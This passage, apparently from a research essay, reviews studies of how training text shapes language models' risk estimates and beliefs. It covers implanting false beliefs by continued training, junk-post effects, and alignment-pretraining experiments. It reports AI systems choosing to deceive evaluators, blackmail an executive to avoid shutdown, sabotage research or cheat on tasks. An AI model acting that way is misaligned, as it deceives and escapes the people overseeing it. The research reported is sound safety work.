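Here the true odds are 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the ratio of coverage rates is 100/0.1 = 1,000, so the odds in the text are 10. A model that has learned to discount heavy coverage would apply only part of that ratio. Raising the ratio to a power *k* captures this:

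stated odds = true odds × (ratio of coverage rates)ᵏ

At *k* = 0 the model corrects fully for coverage, and at *k* = 1 it does not correct at all.

| k | Stated odds | Stated probability of the rare event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |

A halfway correction in this sense still leaves the probability 24 times too high. The power could also exceed 1, since Shwartz and Choi found models that amplified the skew for some events.

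The formula depends only on the ratio of coverage between the two events, so it would give the same answer if journalists wrote ten times as much about both. For the owner of the small accounting firm, the two events are an attacked firm closing and an attacked firm surviving. Suppose 10 in 100 attacked firms close, and each closure gets ten times as many articles as each survival. The true closure rate is 10 percent (odds of 10/90), the rate implied by the text is 53 percent, and a model with *k* = 0.5 would answer 26 percent.

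One answer is not enough to work out *k*. If the true rate is 10 percent and a chatbot replies "35 percent", the coverage ratio could be about 5 with no correction or about 23 with *k* = 0.5. The chatbot might also have exaggerated for a reason unrelated to coverage. Researchers would need to ask about many dangers whose true rates and coverage rates they had measured separately. Taking logarithms gives

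log(stated odds / true odds) = k × log(ratio of coverage rates)

so *k* is the slope of a line through those points. A slope near zero would count against the idea that coverage drives stated risks, even if the model overstated every danger by the same factor.

### How a model could correct for coverage

Besides news, the training corpus contains mortality tables, insurance statistics and articles that debunk popular figures. A model that has learned a published rate can state that rate without inferring it from the number of articles about the risk.

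*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested how well models know such rates, using 169 tasks drawn from ten American datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, income and arrests. A model scored 0 if it did no better than a simple guess, such as giving every answer the same probability, and 100 if its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the data.

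The team tested the models in two ways. In the first, it asked, for instance, whether a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". In the second, it asked for the probability directly and had the model choose from a list of ranges. When the question gave only one characteristic of the person, the best openly available models scored an average of 22 with the first method and 41 with the second. This suggests that a model's stated probability can be closer to the truth than its word probabilities, so results like the one about murder and breathing may exaggerate the problem for users who ask for a number.

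Even so, 41 is a poor score. On a set of harder tasks, giving the national average for everyone, whatever their age or income, would have scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that no model would look good by that standard. The models did best on data about arrests, the census, education and occupations. Exact figures for three of those four are on official websites, but the team found no sign that memorised tables explained the better results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored zero on all 11 tasks where the researchers tried web search, both with and without it. Newer models may do better. The scores measure only the size of an error, so they do not show whether models lean towards alarm.

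Correction could also come from learning which sources to believe, not just how each kind of source tends to write. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models can do this by fine-tuning them on descriptions of fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which contradicted each other. The training data also included descriptions with no outlet named, which matched TechNews in 75, 90 or 100 percent of cases, depending on the version. The models learned to give the answers of the more reliable outlet.

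That is encouraging, but the models had the unattributed descriptions to compare each outlet against. Official counts provide a similar check for deaths, but the corpus contains very little of this kind for closures after cyberattacks, so a model has few chances to learn that security vendors exaggerate.

A model that reasons before answering could work from a base rate. For the accounting firm, it might start with the 6 or 7 percent of all workplaces that close within six months and then adjust for the attack. This only helps if the model uses a suitable rate and adjusts it by a sensible amount. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can also damage calibration.

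### Why correction may fail

Models can recognise a poor source and still follow it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen 200 multiple-choice questions each, along with a predicted answer and the predictor's stated reliability. With four options, a predictor that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than chance, and one that is right 0 percent of the time is a reason to choose a different answer. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases. They also moved more when the stated reliability was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent.

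*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their beliefs after a user told them what a source had said. The size of the change barely correlated with the source's actual reliability (0.089), partly because the models misjudged the sources. When they rated each source first, the changes correlated better with their own ratings (0.46). Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources.

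In both studies, the doubtful claim was in the prompt. A model may treat a claim in the prompt as a hint from the user to follow, and it might handle a claim from its training text differently. Experiments that repeat false claims during training test the effect of training text more directly.

Debunking is an imperfect remedy because an article that explains why the 60 percent figure is baseless has to print it next to the words "small businesses" and "cyberattack". A model that reads the whole passage may learn that the figure is false, but one that has mainly learned which words go together gets another example of the pairing. Many dangers also have no published rate, so a model can estimate their risk only from the coverage.

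### Turning words into numbers

Two studies from August and October 2026 looked for other habits that could inflate a model's estimates. Neither varied the training data, so they can't show that alarmist writing caused their results.

The August study, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per model. The human benchmark combined 20 earlier studies of how people interpret such expressions. Models matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" but gave higher numbers for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

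If a threat report cautiously calls a shutdown "possible", a model could turn that into a probability about 14 points higher than a typical human reader would. The same shift would apply to "recovery is possible", so it would inflate the probability of good outcomes too. The upward shift was about 2.1 points larger on average for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

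Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. Some smaller models barely had a stable scale. When the researchers had models turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number, GPT-5.5 missed the original by 4.5 points on average and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would have missed by 25. A single probability stated by a model like Llama 3 8B is therefore weak evidence of any underlying belief.

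The benchmark draws on human studies from 1990 or earlier, and people may use the words differently now. The researchers also used only one wording of the instructions.

### Mistaking volume for rate

The October study, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the problem of heavy coverage. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, and 100 people on each task. In one task, participants read 39 statements about members of two animal communities and then picked a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. People chose the smaller community 46 percent of the time and the models 15 percent. The gap was smaller in a similar task about investing in one of two companies. There, 40 percent of people chose the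 company with fewer reports, and the models chose it in 31 percent of their answers.

Preferring the larger group may be reasonable. Someone who starts by treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely should estimate 67.9 percent for the larger group and 66.7 percent for the smaller, because more evidence moves the estimate further from 50 percent. A cautious person might also prefer the group with the longer record.

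Mai and colleagues therefore ran further versions with four of the models. When the larger group had a slightly worse record, such as 16 good deeds to 8 bad against 9 to 4, the models chose it significantly more than half the time in seven of eight comparisons. When both groups had the same number of statements but different rates, the models favoured the better group in seven of eight. The models could therefore use the rates, but the amount of evidence often outweighed them. The first test is fairly weak, because 16 to 8 and 9 to 4 are nearly the same rate, and a strong enough initial assumption that groups behave alike could justify choosing the larger one.

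Reasoning step by step reduced the difference between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points for the communities and from 9 to 6 for the companies. If training text has a similar effect, prompting a model to reason might reduce the influence of heavy coverage without removing it. But the models in this study were given every statement and could have counted them. A model has no list of the articles it trained on, so it might rely even more on the volume of coverage when it estimates a risk from memory.

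## Experiments that train models on false claims and junk text

In the third step from web page to answer, the model learns the skew in its training text. Testing this by training models from scratch is expensive, so most researchers take an existing model and continue its next-word training on new text, a method called continual pretraining. In these experiments, no one asked a model how likely a danger was.

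### Overwriting known facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on answers to 52 simple factual questions. They paired each true answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold (it is 79). They then turned the answers into short passages in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, academic papers and social media. In different runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages gave the false answer.

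To measure which answer a model preferred, they used the difference in log-likelihood:

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Here *x* is the question, *y⁺* the true answer and *y⁻* the false one, and each *p* is the model's probability of continuing the question with that whole answer. If a model gives Paris 60 percent and Marseille 20 percent, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The team also had the models write answers and sorted these into true, false and ambiguous.

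When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models chose the false answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases. The rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to above 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent were, peaking at about 64 percent in the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, more than 55 percent of responses flip when 50 to 100 percent of the passages are false, but the detailed results do not support this at 50 percent.

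Roughly 25 to 35 percent of the answers were ambiguous. Without them, the mix of true and false answers comes close to the mix of true and false claims in the training text. In the run with 10 percent false claims and the 3-billion-parameter model, 8 percent of answers were false and 64 percent true, so false answers made up 11 percent of the clear ones. In the half-and-half runs, false answers made up between 36 and 51 percent of the clear ones. The models' existing knowledge that Paris is the capital of France seems to have done little to prevent false answers.

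Models often preferred the true answer for a long stretch of training and then switched suddenly. Early in training, the largest model could produce justifications for its new errors. It wrote, for example, that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later its explanations broke down into repetition. The models' scores on a test of common sense also fell much further than after similar training on true passages.

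This breakdown is a sign of how unnatural the training was. The training text consisted only of passages about the tested facts, with about 47,000 passages per model, or some 900 per fact. The study shows that repetition can overwrite a fact under these conditions, but not how often that happens when the same passages are scattered across the web.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested an idea like the K2 Team's, that scattered errors are harmless noise. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its wrong solutions.

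Krestnikov's measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent when the errors were random and 49 percent when they followed one rule. The same difference appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters. With one other false rule, however, the score was 56 percent, which Krestnikov could not explain.

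When the errors were consistent, their frequency had a large effect. The model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did.

Next-word training therefore filters out some scattered mistakes but does little to correct an error that is the same everywhere, such as the 60 percent figure. The analogy with arithmetic is loose, though, because a model can't check a closure rate the way it can check a sum against other sums.

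### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model trained on a false claim would use it for anything beyond reciting it. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and research papers, that all treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones about recent events to the absurd claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

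The models applied most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use the higher temperature when writing software for an oven. The team also asked for rough estimates that depended indirectly on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, and the answers tended to fit the false version. This is the closest the study came to a risk estimate, but the researchers recorded only which version an answer fitted better, not how far the number had moved.

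Most of the implanted beliefs also survived a challenge. The team told models that their recent training had contained something false and asked them to reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Only belief in the more absurd claims weakened much. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer hardly helped, because it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models gave up a false fact more easily under such pressure when it came from the prompt, even after they had been trained to accept facts supplied that way.

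Plausible false claims were easier to implant. The probability a model gave to the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between claims in how well the training worked. By this measure, invented statistics about cyberattacks should be easy to implant, because few people could say offhand whether the closure rate is 10 or 60 percent.

### Warnings and sources

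Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to the top of every document saying that the document was false and that someone had planted it to mislead language models. The notice weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. A longer notice that listed the false parts did no better. The models could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but they learned the claims anyway.

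That casts doubt on whether articles debunking the 60 percent figure protect models from it. But a debunking article argues against the figure throughout, while these documents followed the notice with about 500 tokens of confidently stated false claims.

The models also believed the claims about equally whether the team rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, although this also made the documents vaguer.

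Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn from a source's record. They gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement carried one of two tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

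The team then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. When tested, the model relied more on the statements that carried the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb text with that tag more readily. This goes further than the result of *Taken out of context*, where models learned which of two outlets to believe about facts they had already seen.

The effect was small, first became noticeable in models of a billion parameters, and grew with model size. When asked directly who a new alias referred to, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain.

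The two studies need not conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model about a thousand aliases per tag from which to judge each tag's reliability, but Slocum and colleagues relied on the reputations that the institutions in their study already had. Security vendors resemble the second case, because there are few confirmed outcomes to expose a vendor's bad record. Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to social media when sources in a prompt disagreed, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

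### An exaggerated story about bushfires

These experiments used invented falsehoods, whereas *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts that exaggerated a real danger. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported taking legal action against 183 people and charging 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

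Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of the 256,000 training tokens. They trained each version three times and then gave the models 12 prompts, such as a request for a public briefing on the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts claimed that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 claims were in answers to the ten prompts that did not mention arson.

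Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. To test the number and the story separately, the researchers wrote passages that changed only one of them. When passages used the phrase "arrests for arson" but gave the correct count of 24, 58 percent of answers still claimed arrests. When passages gave the count as 183 but described the charges accurately, 42 percent of answers repeated the number and none claimed arrests.

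The team also asked how many people police had charged and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. Between an early point in training and the end, replies giving the false figure, 183, fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but replies on the wrong side of a threshold rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models mostly stopped giving the false figure but continued to overstate the number charged.

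Such a process could lead a chatbot to answer "perhaps 35 percent" for the accounting firm, with the original 60 percent no longer visible. But the evidence is thin. Models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96 cases, often answering 133 without having seen the posts, so the posts account for a modest part of the error. The corrected posts brought the count down to 48. These results come from one model and one story, with three training runs per version.

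Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment suggests that a model can repeat a falsehood but seldom act on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the wrong capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The rule picked the wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

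The claims in *Believe It or Not* may have spread so much further because the documents stating them were more varied. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made little difference to direct answers but greatly improved how well a claim carried over to related questions. If most pages repeat the 60 percent figure in the same words, a model might readily quote it but rarely use it when estimating a particular firm's risk.

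Retraining a model on true statements can also correct one answer without correcting others that depend on it. In one version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones and then retrained the model on the true ones. It again preferred the right capital at least 96 percent of the time, but its accuracy on the cards was 10.8 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy on the cards after retraining was 82.7 percent.

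### Junk posts

Alarmist writing often contains no specific false claim, so its tone might matter as well. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families on posts from Twitter (now X). One of their two definitions of junk was short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison models were trained on posts of more than 100 tokens that had drawn no response.

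The other definition is closer to alarmist content. The team had GPT-4o-mini label posts as junk if they contained exaggerated claims, conspiracy theories or clickbait, and used posts it rated as high quality for comparison. The labels matched human judgements 76 percent of the time. But the junk category also included spam and boasts about exotic holidays, so it only roughly represents writing that exaggerates danger. Under both definitions, the junk and comparison sets had 1.22 million tokens each, and the team then gave every model the same short instruction training.

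Both kinds of junk damaged reasoning and the handling of long texts. Short, popular posts usually did more harm than sensational ones. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also varied the share of junk:

| Measure | Kind of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | Short, popular | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
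| | Sensational | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 | 77.2 |
| Long texts | Short, popular | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 93.9 |
| | Sensational | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Short, popular | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 61.4 |
| | Sensational | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 61.4 |
| Neuroticism | Short, popular | 24.2 | 24.4 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
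| | Sensational | 26.4 | 31.1 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 22.0 | 33.5 |

As the share of short, popular posts in the training data rose, the model's reasoning got steadily worse. Sensational posts had almost no effect on reasoning unless they made up the whole training set, and replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to prevent the damage. On harmful requests, training on the high-quality comparison posts raised the model's score from 61.4 to 83.8, nearly as high as training on only sensational posts did. This suggests that continued training itself raised the score, even without junk.

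Neuroticism is the measure most relevant to alarm. It comes from a multiple-choice personality test about how the model would act in everyday situations. The score went up and down as the share of sensational junk increased, and was lower with pure sensational junk (22.0) than with none (26.4). It rose somewhat with short, popular posts, but every retrained version scored below the original model. These results don't support the idea that exaggerated posts make a model gloomier in general, though a personality score is not a risk estimate.

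The damage to reasoning lasted. After training Llama on short, popular posts, the team trained it further on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best retrained version still scored 17.3 points below the original model on science questions. Post-training doesn't automatically undo the effects of bad text, though the team did not report this test for sensational posts.

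### How much text is enough

The experiments used very different amounts of false or junk text:

| Study | False or junk text | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | Up to about 900 short passages per fact | 10 to 100% |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents per claim in the main runs | About half |
| Tian and Rizoiu (bushfires) | 100 short passages | 1.76% |
| Xing and colleagues | Up to 1.22 million tokens, read three times | 0 to 100% |

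In smaller runs, Slocum and colleagues found that models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Five million tokens is one three-millionth of FineWeb's 15 trillion. A popular statistic could plausibly appear on several thousand web pages, so a natural corpus could contain as many documents repeating it as these runs used, but they would make up a much smaller share of the training data.

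It is unclear whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters more. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant. Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which manipulating 0.1 percent of the pretraining data implanted false beliefs and other unwanted behaviour that survived post-training. In FineWeb, 0.1 percent would be 15 billion tokens. No single statistic takes up that much text, but alarmist writing as a whole might.

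A claim's share of the whole corpus also differs from its share of the text on its own subject. The two were the same in *Layer of Truth*, because the corpus contained only text on that subject, but they can differ widely on the web. Pages that give a closure rate for attacked firms are a tiny fraction of the corpus, but most of those pages may give 60 percent. If a claim's effect depends on its share within the subject, the runs with 90 percent false passages may be a fair comparison for an invented statistic after all.

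These experiments probably overstate the effect because they present the false text in a concentrated block at the end of training, whereas in pretraining such pages are scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. The closest equivalent in ordinary training is midtraining.

The experiments establish that models can absorb a specific false claim when many passages repeat it consistently, even with a warning attached. But newspapers give a distorted picture of the causes of death mainly by choosing which true events to report, and none of these teams trained a model on a lopsided selection of true reports. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the 60 percent figure than about the effect a thousand accurate stories of bankrupt firms might have.

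## Experiments that vary how much text about dangerous AI a model reads

Tice and colleagues trained new models and spread the added text throughout pretraining, whereas most of the experiments with false claims and junk posts added text to an existing model. The added text was about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. Researchers call such systems misaligned, meaning that they act against what their developers or users intend.

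The team suspected that this writing could be self-fulfilling. If a prompt begins with "You are an AI assistant", a model that has learned to predict stories about treacherous AI may continue it the way those stories usually go.

### Four models and a two-choice test

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM in pretraining. Midtraining added another 50 billion tokens, including multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format.

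The unfiltered model got this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the team removed most pages that mention AI. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI takes the misaligned action, and in the other it takes the aligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI avoided the alternative.

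The test has 4,174 short scenarios, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blogs, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified, or to the AI's own values while fooling the evaluators. The model under test answers A or B. The team asked each question in eight formats (four wordings, each with both orders of the options) and averaged the results.

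For 2,671 of the scenarios, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents per scenario in each set. That is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant a false claim. The other 1,503 scenarios came from the textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the added text. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

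| Version | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Stories of misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on questions that matched the stories and had no effect on the others. This may be partly because the ordinary web already contains many stories of menacing AI, so adding more has little effect.

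A model that guessed at random would score 50 percent, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the team averaged scores over both orders of the options. The unfiltered model scored close to that, at 45 percent, and had the strongest bias toward one answer position of all the models. Part of the gap between it and the filtered model may therefore come from confusion about the questions rather than from a learned expectation that AI behaves badly.

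The team had the budget to train each version only once. It also reused the unfiltered model's pretraining from an earlier project, and the models with added stories read their text in a different order. The published error margins cover differences between question formats, not between training runs, so a second run might have reversed a 6-point difference. Variation between runs is a much less likely explanation for a drop from 45 to 9 percent.

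### What the blocklist removed

The filter matched keywords, so it removed pages whether or not they exaggerated. It dropped any page with one of 221 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "LLM" or "transformer". It also dropped pages that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a threatening word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". These pairs accounted for most of the removals.

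Tice and colleagues wanted their blocklist to catch all 230 pages about threatening AI or other hostile non-human minds in a labelled sample of 529, so they accepted many false positives. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data.

Much of the removed text was not alarmist. A page about electrical transformers or a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that mentions a dangerous staircase would match. The removed documents that the team prints include a sober report on a public meeting about military AI and a podcast excerpt that is mostly an advertisement for a professional networking course.

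Two of the twenty most frequent triggers were "risk" combined with "agents" and "risk" combined with "MI". "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but doctors also use it for a heart attack, and insurance agents also write about risk. The filtered model may therefore have read less than the others about ordinary dangers as well as about AI. This matters little for a test about scheming machines, but it would matter considerably if someone asked the filtered model how likely a heart attack is.

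The filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI. To keep the corpus the same size, the team repeated pages that had passed, so the filtered model trained on some text twice. Its answers to personality questions were also closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. The fall from 45 to 31 percent thus came from removing nearly all writing about AI, plus a good deal of other text, and it is unknown how much of the fall came from removing exaggeration.

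### After post-training

The models had the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The team also trained versions in which the stories appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of continual pretraining. Those versions were trained on about 500 million tokens of stories, a tenth as much as the models that had stories throughout their training.

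| Stories added | When | Base model, matching questions | After post-training, matching questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| None, AI text filtered out | – | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 51% | 27% | 19% |
| | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 38% |
| | Final billion tokens | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9% | 13% | 10% |
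| | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| | Final billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 13% |

In this version of the test, the prompt for the post-trained models left out the sentence telling them they were an AI. When the team restored that sentence, the unfiltered model's rate on the matching questions rose to 41 percent, while the filtered model's stayed at 31 percent. So the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points in the base models to between 4 and 10 points in the post-trained models, depending on the prompt.

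Surprisingly, the model that read stories of misaligned AI throughout its training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it still made fewer misaligned choices, at 21 percent against 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cannot explain why the same model's misaligned choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, when the share of stories in its text had not changed.

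Late stories had the opposite effect. They pushed the base models well above 50 percent, which guessing can't explain, and about 10 points of the increase remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues reported a similar result in their December 2025 first draft, in which they added misaligned stories only in midtraining. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 60 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the unfiltered one.

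That draft also reported that further training on harmless material, such as programming exercises, brought the misalignment back. The team withdrew this claim after a larger test. In the final version, models mostly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training.

If stated risks respond to text in the same way, when a model reads alarmist pages during training could matter more than how many it reads. A small amount in midtraining might raise its risk estimates even if a larger amount spread over pretraining did not. The alarmist pages that get past developers' strict late-stage filters would then be especially important.

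The team also gave models long works of fiction with an admirable AI character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents written around the test scenarios did. None of the added text had much effect on the base models' scores for the five standard personality traits, including neuroticism. As with Xing and colleagues' sensational posts, there is little sign that dark material makes a model's answers gloomier in general.

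### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same kind of training on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three runs. One model read 230,000 of the Tice team's documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another read the same number about misaligned AI, and the third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason by being rewarded for correct answers to mathematics, programming and other problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

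On the Tice team's own two-choice questions, the model trained on aligned stories behaved best and the one trained on misaligned stories behaved worst, as expected. All three models behaved better than those in the original study. The differences between them were smaller than in that study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The difference between the model given aligned stories and the model given misaligned stories mostly disappeared in conversation. Korbak and colleagues ran seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two models scored about the same on five of them. The model given aligned stories behaved better in a blackmail scenario, and the model given misaligned stories behaved better on a test that presents hard trade-offs affecting people's well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model given no added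 documents.

In the last group of tests, the models had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems that are impossible to solve without cheating. The three models' average results on these tasks did not differ significantly.

OpenAI offers several explanations. Both sets of documents discuss how an AI might go wrong, which may make the issue more prominent to a model whatever the AI in the story decides. That would explain why even the misaligned stories sometimes helped. There may have been too little text, or midtraining may come too late to produce an effect that survives so much further training. The researchers also warn that such documents could make a model better at detecting tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

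The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Tice and colleagues measured alignment with two-choice questions, and OpenAI found an effect in the same direction on those questions. OpenAI's null results come from chat and agent tests, which are less like the stories. The Tice team's models were too weak for the agent tests. When the team asked its models open-ended chat questions after further training on harmful advice, its aligned stories gave no protection either. The later training also differed. The Tice team's models imitated example answers and learned from preferred ones, while OpenAI's went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, which can change the answer a model would otherwise give.

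Geodesic Research, the British non-profit that ran the original experiments, has since accepted part of this. It now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when a model goes through the post-training that commercial developers use.

### Stories about a well-behaved Claude

Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents and different later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In that test, an AI reading a company's emails learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

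The researchers suspected that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chats and had not prepared the models to act on their own. A model without that preparation might treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fall back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the suspicion, because safety training had shaped the character called Claude and not AI characters in general.

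They therefore trained base models on two kinds of synthetic text. One discussed the company's constitution, which sets out the values and character Claude should have. The other consisted of stories that show an AI acting on those values and describe its reasons. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training on the stories alone noticeably lowered the rate of misbehaviour with as few as 14 million tokens.

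The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's training rewarded solving problems, which did not reinforce what the model had learned from the stories. Anthropic's documents explained a set of principles and attached them to a named character, whereas OpenAI's described unnamed or invented AIs in particular predicaments.

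Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic added stories in which AI behaves well, but they did not remove or add stories in which it behaves badly, the test that would matter most for alarmist writing. They think Claude's bad expectations most likely came from science fiction. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because good examples can improve a model whatever caused its original faults.

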